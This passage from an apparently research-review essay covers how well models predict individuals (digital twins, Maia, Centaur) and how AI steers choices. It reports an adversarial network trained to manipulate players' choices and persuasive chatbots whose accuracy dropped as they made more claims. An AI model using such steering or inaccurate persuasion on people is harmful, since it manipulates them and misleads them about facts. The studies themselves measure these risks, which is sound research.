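Sivak and colleagues estimated the limit that chance sets on prediction by simulating couples who all acted on their intentions. Some conceived quickly and others slowly, some lost pregnancies, and some had children because contraception failed, so even a model that knew every intention would make mistakes. The range in the table depends mainly on how many births result from failed contraception. The limit is well above what any team achieved, though it is probably too high because real people also separate and change their minds. Missing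 information, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance must account for the gap, but nobody knows in what proportions.

A larger sample alone would probably not close the gap. The register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people. Adding its forecasts to the survey model did raise F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. Part of that gain came from the registers' extra information and part from their size.

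The competition took place in 2024, so its language model is old by 2026 standards. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a newer language model that predicts the next event in a person's life from long-running surveys. It got both the type of event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, about three times as often as the next-best deep-learning model. Language models can evidently predict more from some records than earlier methods could. But the model still got the event or the age wrong nearly two times in three, and it had to predict only the next event.

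### Groups are easier than individuals

A shopkeeper who can't predict what any single customer will buy may still know quite precisely how much coffee to order. Suppose 100 customers each have a 50% chance of buying one cup of coffee on Friday, independently of one another. He can predict each customer's choice no better than a coin toss. But he can expect to sell between 40 and 60 cups on about 96% of Fridays, because unexpected purchases roughly balance unexpected refusals. With 10,000 customers, the share who buy coffee would usually be within one percentage point of half.

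Lundberg and colleagues likewise argue that researchers can estimate a group's average life outcomes well even when its members differ greatly. Errors can also cancel within one person's record. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for outcomes that combined several survey questions, such as a scale of material hardship, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

Individual differences cancel out only if people vary independently. A group forecast can therefore go badly wrong when something affects everyone at once, such as heavy rain that may keep all of a shop's 10,000 customers at home. Still, a company that wants to sell more coffee or a campaign that wants to win an election needs only to shift an average. Someone who depends on one official's decision has a harder task.

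### Beating chess players and predicting them

Chess is an unusually clean test of whether a machine that outplays people can also predict them, because computers beat every human and websites have recorded hundreds of millions of human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested how often chess programs chose the same move as a human player in the same position. They grouped the players by rating, from 1100 to 1900 on a site where the average was 1525, and used about 500,000 positions from each group.

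McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared two strong chess engines, Stockfish and Leela, with their own program, Maia. Leela learned to win by playing against itself. Maia uses the same kind of neural network, but it learned to guess the next move in human games. They trained a separate version of Maia for each rating level, on 12 million games apiece.

| Program | Rating of the players it matched best | Moves matched |
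|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching to depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, a very strong version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

The engines matched people's moves fairly often because people often play good moves. But Stockfish predicted human moves almost equally well at depths 11, 13 and 15, even though its strength differed considerably between those depths. Engines are so strong because they look ahead through possible replies, yet when McIlroy-Young and colleagues added this search to Maia, its accuracy fell by five to ten percentage points. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela, which was trained to win and therefore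 to avoid them.

Being far better than an opponent at chess therefore doesn't make a system equally good at predicting that opponent's moves. This is only limited comfort, because a developer could build a system that does both. Turning an engine's design into a predictor of people took a different training goal and many human games, so the developer would need those too. The result suggests that skill at predicting people depends on what a system learns from, so restricting access to records of human behaviour might limit that skill somewhat.

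Later versions have improved. *Amadeus* (2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, although the test positions may not be comparable with those of 2020. Such figures are unlikely to approach 100% because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position.

Maia and its successor, Maia-2, model chess players of a given strength, not particular people. An early attempt to model individuals needed about 5,000 of a player's games before it improved on Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* describes a method that begins with a set of well-documented players and adapts to a new one from only 20 games, which adds about 1.9 percentage points to its accuracy. How predictable a move is apparently depends mostly on the position and the player's general level. Yet people's play is distinctive enough that, according to *Amadeus*, programs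 can identify a player from her moves alone, which is evidently much easier than predicting her next move.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that counting matched moves ignores the natural variation in how people decide. If a woman usually drinks tea but sometimes coffee, a model that always predicts tea scores higher on that measure than one that chooses each drink as often as she does.

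## Language models that imitate individuals, 2022 to 2026

A language model can learn to imitate a person from almost anything she has said or written, whereas a chess program can learn a player's habits only from her games. Researchers first used this ability to imitate groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) credits Argyle and colleagues with introducing "silicon samples", in which a language model answers a survey as a series of imagined respondents. Other researchers then tried to imitate particular people, which let them check the model's answers against each person's own.

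### What goes in and what is scored

Researchers use three main methods to make a language model imitate a person. They can give the model a short description of the person, give it a long record of what she has said, or fine-tune it (train it further) on the recorded choices of many people.

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether Ruth, an invented respondent, would say she'd buy 30 pouches of fruit juice for $9.43. This question and the two in the table about her shopping habits come from the Twin-2K-500 survey. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) reproduces all three.

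| Method | What the model receives about Ruth | What it learns from other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Description | She is 58, lives in Ohio, finished high school and votes Republican | Nothing |
| Interview or survey history | Hundreds of her earlier answers, including that she never has trouble limiting her spending and that common brands interest her less | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Either of the above, or her earlier choices in the same experiment | How thousands of people answered or chose |

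The model doesn't see Ruth's answer to the juice question. Suppose she said no. The simplest way to score the model is to give it one point for predicting "no" and nothing for predicting "yes". A finer method uses the probability p that the model gave to her real answer:

score = −ln p

Lower scores are better. A model that gave "no" an 80% chance scores 0.22, one that gave it 50% scores 0.69, and one that gave it 20% scores 1.61. The score penalises a model for giving a high probability to the wrong answer and rewards it for giving near-even odds when Ruth could answer either way.

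### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours in the summer of 2024. The researchers took most of the questions from an existing study of American lives. The interviewer began by asking for the person's life story and improvised follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

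Park and colleagues first built their simulations with GPT-4o and later rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. They put each person's material into the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. So that the model couldn't simply copy an answer from the interview, they removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The table gives the results for the remaining 150. Its last column uses the most common answer as the baseline and people's own consistency as the ceiling.

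| Method | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency | Share of the distance from baseline to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with a demographic description | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned, with the same material | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
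| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A demographic description barely improved Opus 5.5's predictions over guessing the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers, the model closed two-thirds of the gap to the ceiling. This is strong evidence that a language model can learn a good deal about a particular person's attitudes from what she says about herself.

Some of this was simple retrieval, because the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions, even though nobody had asked those questions. For about four in ten, the interviews contained information the model could reason from. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

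When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text, equivalent to about 24 minutes of conversation, provided roughly three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over predicting the most common answer. An assistant that someone talks to every day would soon have more material than that.

More information about people did not make the simulations more accurate in the economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the richest material were off by 0.29 on average, and those with only a demographic description were off by 0.27. Guessing the average choice in each game would have been off by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions, so there was room for more accurate predictions.

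The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to those that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves but not what they do when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of behaviour, and cite earlier work in which a log of someone's everyday computer use predicted what she did later. If they are right, a company that holds such logs may be able to predict choices better than one that conducts interviews.

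The simulations also exaggerated how much people respond to a change in their circumstances. In five psychology experiments, even the best-informed simulations typically showed effects about five times as large as those in the human participants. A shopkeeper who tested vouchers on simulated customers would probably overestimate the vouchers' effect on real ones. The simulations did rank the five effects in roughly the right order of size, but five experiments are too few to rely on.

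Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the later revisions afterwards.

### High accuracy with little knowledge of the person

Twin-2K-500 gave its digital twins even more structured information than Park and colleagues had, including answers to 279 personality questions and 85 questions that tested cognitive skills. The twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 87.7% of the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. But most of that accuracy may have depended little on the 500 answers each person gave.

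A team that included Toubia, who led the original survey, later compared the twins with models given less information. The comparison covered 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, and *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the results.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% |
| Nothing | 73.4% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
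| The full survey history | 74.8% |

A model given no information about the person achieved 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers. The difference in performance between a model given 14 facts and one given the full history was small enough to be due to chance.

A model can score high accuracy while capturing little about individuals, as two hypothetical digital twins illustrate. In this example, four people answer a question on a seven-point scale, and each prediction earns partial credit based on how close it is to the person's answer.

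| Person | Real answer | Twin A | Twin B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | | 92% | 67% |

Twin A gives everyone the average answer, so its predictions for Ruth and Cara are the same. Twin B puts everyone in the right order but always answers two points too low. Anyone who noticed this error could add two points and predict all four people perfectly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* argues that, for real LLM twins, a small sample of human answers can correct an error that affects everybody equally but can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack.

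Correlation across people measures this knowledge directly. A correlation of 1 means that the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the tests by Toubia's team, the average was 0.197. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r lets a predictor say correctly which of two people scored higher with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

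For r = 0.197 this is about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, as one would expect if the model stayed close to a typical answer.

Some correlations are much less informative. Park and colleagues compared each person's five personality traits with the simulated ones and found a correlation of 0.73 even when the model had only a demographic description. Yet its average error was the same as if it had given everyone the average score. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can get the relative levels of someone's traits roughly right without knowing anything about her.

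In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran the Twin-2K-500 tasks on six models and found the same contrast. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and the correlations within each person's answers were medium to large. But the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

Shopping is a harder test, because the answer is a plain yes or no and there is no partial credit. Deng and colleagues gave a small model the full survey histories of 30 people and asked which of 20 products each would buy. It was right about 57% of the time, while the people themselves gave the same answer on both occasions 85% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 62% when the researchers replaced the full history with evidence from only seven questions, about spending restraint and a taste for unusual brands, and a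 rule for using it. The model had evidently had useful information in front of it without knowing what to do with it. (These were answers to survey questions, and nobody had to pay for the juice.)

People's ordinary writing seems to be a poorer source for imitating them than their answers to direct questions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. Reading the posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait and often gave moderate scores to people at the extremes. When the researchers supplied someone's actual trait scores, GPT-4's answers reflected them fairly consistently, so its main difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. All four models were old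 by 2026, and newer ones may infer more from the same text.

Other twins have distinguished between people much better. Kinzinger and Hartmann built theirs from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people since the 1980s and resembles the mixed records that companies keep on their customers. They tested the twins' predictions for 500 people on 183 questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, which would rank two people correctly about 70% of the time.

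The difference may come mainly from the questions. The German panel covers jobs, families and household equipment, where one answer often predicts another and little changes from year to year. Many of the Twin-2K-500 tasks are puzzles from behavioural economics, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that they have no obvious connection with a respondent's demographic or personality data. In Zhang and Ma's tests of personality prediction, a selection of relevant answers worked nearly as well as a person's whole record. A twin's accuracy therefore depends less on the amount of data about a person than on whether that data is relevant to the question.

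### Centaur

Ruth's twin has to answer a question she has never seen before. But in many psychology experiments, people make the same kind of choice dozens of times, so a model can learn from their earlier choices, as Shannon's coin-matching machine did.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in *Nature*, describes Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in experiments described in plain language. The researchers fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each record contains the instructions and what the participant saw and chose at every step.

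Centaur predicted the behavior of people it had not been trained on better than psychologists' existing models did, although many of those models were designed for one kind of task. It could also predict behavior when researchers gave familiar tasks new cover stories, such as turning a gambling game into a fishing game, altered the structure of tasks, or tried kinds of experiment that were missing from the training data. Its range was much broader than that of any earlier predictor. Maia, for instance, predicts only chess moves.

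The critics mostly dispute what this success means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices. Centaur would probably do well on any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from human minds.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about the two-step task, a game in which each first choice usually leads to a particular second choice. Some players work out which first choice is most likely to lead to a reward, while others repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of these strategies, but no part of it explicitly evaluates the first choice as a planner would. Its average score on people's choices in this task was 0.51, which corresponds to giving the option they actually took a probability of about 60%.

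Critics have also replaced the task instructions and found Centaur's answers largely unchanged. A person given new instructions would choose differently, so this suggests Centaur relies heavily on patterns in the earlier choices and much less on understanding the task. If so, its predictions might fail exactly when a person has a new reason to behave differently.

Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, has since reported with a larger group that Centaur also outperforms its parent model on experiments collected later. This is further evidence that its skill carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't settle whether Centaur follows instructions.

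Whether Centaur thinks as people do hardly matters if the goal is only to forecast their choices, but it matters more for steering those choices, because a model that only continues old patterns gives little guidance about what people will do when their situation changes.

### Whether more capable models predict people better

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether progress in AI also improves the prediction of people. It introduces Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, and uses it to compare base models with post-trained ones. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows requests, reasons step by step or handles images.

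In one experiment in the collection, participants had to say whether strings of letters were English words, and one of them rejected "seaplane". A good assistant would accept the word, but a good predictor would assign some probability to this person getting it wrong on that trial.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, across three families of models and a range of sizes. The loss averaged 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. The losses were small on average and largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where people's mistakes are often systematic. The post-trained models also guessed the most likely response less accurately, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the loss.

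The loss has grown in newer models. In four successive generations of the Qwen family it was 0.02, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16. This shows that the newer assistants use less of what their base models have learned about people. They don't necessarily predict people worse than older assistants did, because the base models improved over the same period.

Larger models probably predict better, but the evidence is incomplete. The best predictor was the base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Later Qwen generations had no base models that large for Binz and colleagues to test.

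Telling the models a participant's age, sex, nationality, education or diagnoses made almost no difference. Demographic descriptions also failed in Park and colleagues' survey. Park and colleagues did succeed with interviews, but those contain far more information. The records in Psych-201 also include the participant's earlier choices, so a description may have had little to add.

Some of Zhang and Ma's twins failed because they were too accurate about the world. When people estimate the number of countries in Africa, their guesses tend to shift towards an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Twins built on one model gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins built on five of the models did. Progress does not inevitably lead to such failures, however. DeepSeek V4-Flash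 reproduced 11 of the 16 effects that the human sample had shown, while its predecessor, DeepSeek V3.1, reproduced seven, even though the newer model's overall accuracy was slightly lower.

Park and colleagues' project provides the clearest sign that better models can learn more about individuals. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, GPT-4o simulations given interviews and survey answers predicted people's General Social Survey answers 86% as accurately as people repeated their own, and Opus 5.5 reached 92%. On a scale where guessing the most common answer scores 0% and matching people's own consistency scores 100%, that is a rise from roughly 45% to 67%, though changes in the prompts may account for some of it. Predictions in the economic games didn't improve. The average error with interviews was 0.284 for GPT-4o and 0.285 for Opus 5.5.

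Training on other participants' data raised the survey score more than using a stronger model did. Given the same material, Opus 5.5 scored 72.8% and Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 69.0%. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised its score to 75.2%. A collection of decision trees, with no language model, reached 72.6% by learning from other people's answers to the same questions. But both methods only work if people have already answered the question, so Opus 5.5 would have the advantage on a question that nobody has asked before.

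Deng and colleagues also found no reliable gain from larger models in their shopping test. With only 30 people, however, they could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

The newest models are good at estimating how whole populations will answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* tested Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on European survey questions. On new questions, matching the real distribution would have required moving about 3.7% of Opus 5's predicted answers to a different option, and about 3.3% of Opus 5.5's. The older Opus 5 was better at predicting the direction in which groups differ, scoring 82.9% against 80.9% for Opus 5.5. A specialised system that runs on a laptop scored 84.3%.

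Researchers have tested Opus 5.5 thoroughly on predicting the attitudes of individual Americans, and less extensively on predicting their choices in games. The findings about post-training come only from models that developers publish for download, because researchers have to compare the post-trained model with its base version. Outside researchers can't do this for Claude, so they don't know how much better its base model might be at predicting people.

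These studies also didn't test people who were trying to avoid being predicted, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well a twin would predict such people. Park and colleagues paid people $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, and the participants had no reason to mislead the interviewer.

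## Experiments in steering people's choices, 2020 to 2026

A digital twin may correctly predict that Ruth won't buy the fruit juice, but to sell it to her, a shop needs to know how she would respond to each thing it could show or offer her, including things it has never tried.

Suppose a shop can send an advertisement for coffee to one of four customers. The numbers are invented.

| Customer | Chance of buying without the advertisement | Chance with it | Effect (percentage points) |
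|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| Paul | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Mei | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Omar | 20% | 12% | −8 |

Ines is the most likely to buy, but the advertisement affects her least. Sending it to her gains the shop a hundredth of a sale on average, while sending it to Mei gains a quarter of a sale. Advertisements irritate Omar, so sending him one loses sales.

As with the shopkeeper's vouchers, the shop would need an experiment to learn the advertisement's effect, and even then it would learn only the average for a group of customers. It can't directly measure the effect on Mei, because on any given Friday she either sees the advertisement or doesn't. The shop would have to assume that she responds like people who resemble her.

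Researchers often predict something close to an effect rather than the effect itself. In the preprint *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) built language-model simulations, or "twins", of 301 young smokers and predicted how they would rate messages about quitting. The best twins matched a smoker's exact rating on a five-point scale up to 49% of the time, compared with at most 39% for models that hadn't seen the person's earlier ratings. But a smoker can rate a message highly and keep smoking, so these predictions don't show which message would help that person quit.

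### A machine trained to steer

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan ran the clearest laboratory test of steering. They trained a small neural network to predict people's next choices in a simple game from their earlier choices and rewards. They then used this network as a simulated player and trained a second system, the adversary, to steer its choices. The adversary practised on a simulation because it needed far more games than people could play. It then played against real people recruited online.

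In the first game, people made 100 choices between a left and a right square, and some choices earned a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it controlled the timing. Its objective was to make people choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. The simulated player was based on the games of 484 people. Against the adversary, 157 other people chose the target 70% of the time.

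The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people saw. It assigned rewards to the target square when a person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one. If she started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring her back.

The second game showed people 350 shapes. They had to press a key for the common shape and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could only rearrange the order of the shapes and had no access to anyone's responses. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

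The third was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could pass some to the other player. The experimenters tripled the amount passed, and the other player could return any amount. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then less and less, and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 players than a player that made random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them.

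Steering of this kind requires good predictions in unusual situations. People's ordinary games contain few examples of someone hiding rewards from them, so the simulated player has to extrapolate. This may partly explain why the adversary got the simulated player to make the target choice 76.4% of the time but real people only 70% of the time, though Dezfouli and colleagues also point to differences between the groups they recruited.

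Knowing how people learn made a large difference, since an adversary trained to exploit a standard learning algorithm instead got the simulated people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time. But a general understanding of people may be enough. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition that the first game came from, which sought the best way to bias people's choices. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that reached 69.8% without a trained model of human choice. The entry relied on the idea that people are drawn to regularity, so it rewarded the target in a steady pattern, stopped the pattern when a person tried the other square, and restarted it once they returned.

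Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm beat every other entry. The organisers' own paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), nevertheless concludes that designing rewards with quantitative models was the most successful approach. Whichever is right, an algorithm could steer people about as well as Dezfouli's adversary did while knowing nothing about them except what they had just chosen. (Someone who tossed a coin before every choice would have held either algorithm to about 50%.)

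These games differ greatly from ordinary life. People had no reason to prefer one square to the other, and they could win 50 cents at most. The algorithm decided every consequence of their choices, and nobody was there to warn them. Outside the laboratory, nudges (small changes in how choices are presented, meant to change behaviour) have had much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an estimated average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after allowing for unpublished failures, compared with 1.16 for their own algorithm. An app that decides which of a user's posts get attention controls more of the consequences of people's choices than a shop does, but users can still close the app.

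### Arguments with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could change people's existing opinions, and whether personal data helped. In the study, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement before and after the debate.

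With the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. Even odds would become 1.81 to 1, so Salvi and colleagues also say that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper originally concluded that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) acknowledged in *Author Correction* that the calculation was wrong. In the corrected comparison, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Personal data raised the odds of persuasion by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment was too small to tell whether the data helped a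 great deal or not at all.

A much larger project found that they helped only slightly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a preprint later published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations shifted people's stated agreement with a position by an average of 9.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

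| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.50 |

The personal data included the person's initial opinion, their written reasons for it and, in some versions, nine other facts about them. None of the methods for using this information added more than one point.

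The fourth change resembles Dezfouli's method. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each would be. At every turn, it chose the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This raised a small open model's effect from about six points to nine, similar to a much larger commercial model's. On commercial models, the method added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

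Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehoods didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to provide information. The errors may be a by-product of making many claims.

Why did personal data help so little? Knowing whom you are talking to is useful only if different people need different arguments. Suppose argument A moves half of the public by 12 points and the other half by eight, while argument B does the reverse. A persuader who uses one argument on everyone gets an average of ten points, and one who knows which half each person belongs to gets 12. But if argument A moves everyone by 12 points and B moves everyone by eight, that knowledge adds nothing. In general,

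gain from personal data = average effect of each person's best argument − effect of the best single argument

The measured gain of 0.43 points may be small because people respond to much the same arguments, or because the models had the wrong facts or used them poorly. The models had far less to work with than the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues gave their simulations. Even a model with no file on someone can answer the objections she raises during the conversation. The result therefore shows only that a short file compiled in advance adds little, not that knowledge of a person is useless.

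### Champions, canvassers and AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled humans can persuade as well as these models, as might be expected if personal data isn't what makes the models persuasive. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, was first posted in June 2026 and has since been revised. It covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten political issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

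The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic. The AI systems' own effect was about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
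| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The 13-point shift doesn't measure the share of people who changed sides.

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the gap closed. The AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

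The AI's lead over champions therefore doesn't seem to come from a deeper understanding of the person it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it mainly to how many factual claims the AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

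But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Long, fast replies also leave people less time to think of objections, so slowing the AI changed more than the amount of information.

Making many claims may also partly replace personalisation. Suppose one argument in ten would sway a particular person, and nobody knows which. A persuader who makes four arguments has a 34% chance of including at least one that works on her (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). With 37 arguments the chance is 98%, so the persuader has less need to know anything about her beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of several possible explanations that their data can't separate.

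The people being persuaded were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

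This is good evidence that AI can change real decisions, and not just survey answers, at least when little is at stake. But all the persuaders had to type their messages without pasting in prepared text, and everyone was talking to strangers. A canvasser might do better in person, and a friend might do better still.

### After the conversation

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the debater experiments again, five to ten months after they had talked about politics. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the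 first.

The two follow-ups covered different models and people, but together they suggest that most of an effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would have been left after five months, but about 14% remained after five to ten months.

A persuader also has to get people's attention. Participants received about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would volunteer for one with a political campaign. If 2% did, a 13-point effect on them would raise average support by 0.26 points, which is less than the effect of a leaflet that moved every voter by half a point. The increase would shrink to about 0.04 points several months later.

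This is less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already use, because it wouldn't have to recruit an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

The experiments also gave each person one persuader at a time. In an election, people would hear from both sides, and if both used equally good systems, their effects might largely cancel out. But competition protects people only if the competing systems are independent. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best systems could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites election experiments in which an AI advocate moved people's preferences between candidates more than video advertising typically does, but it warns against assuming effects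 of the same size in medicine.

### From one answer to a script

Moving an answer by 13 points is very different from scripting someone's life, which would mean steering her through a planned sequence of choices. Suppose a script has ten steps and each works 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will run to the end with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Ten steps in a row will all work 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time, and 90% of the time if each works 99% of the time. Dezfouli's adversary had complete control of a trivial game, yet even at its success rate, ten steps in a row would rarely all work.

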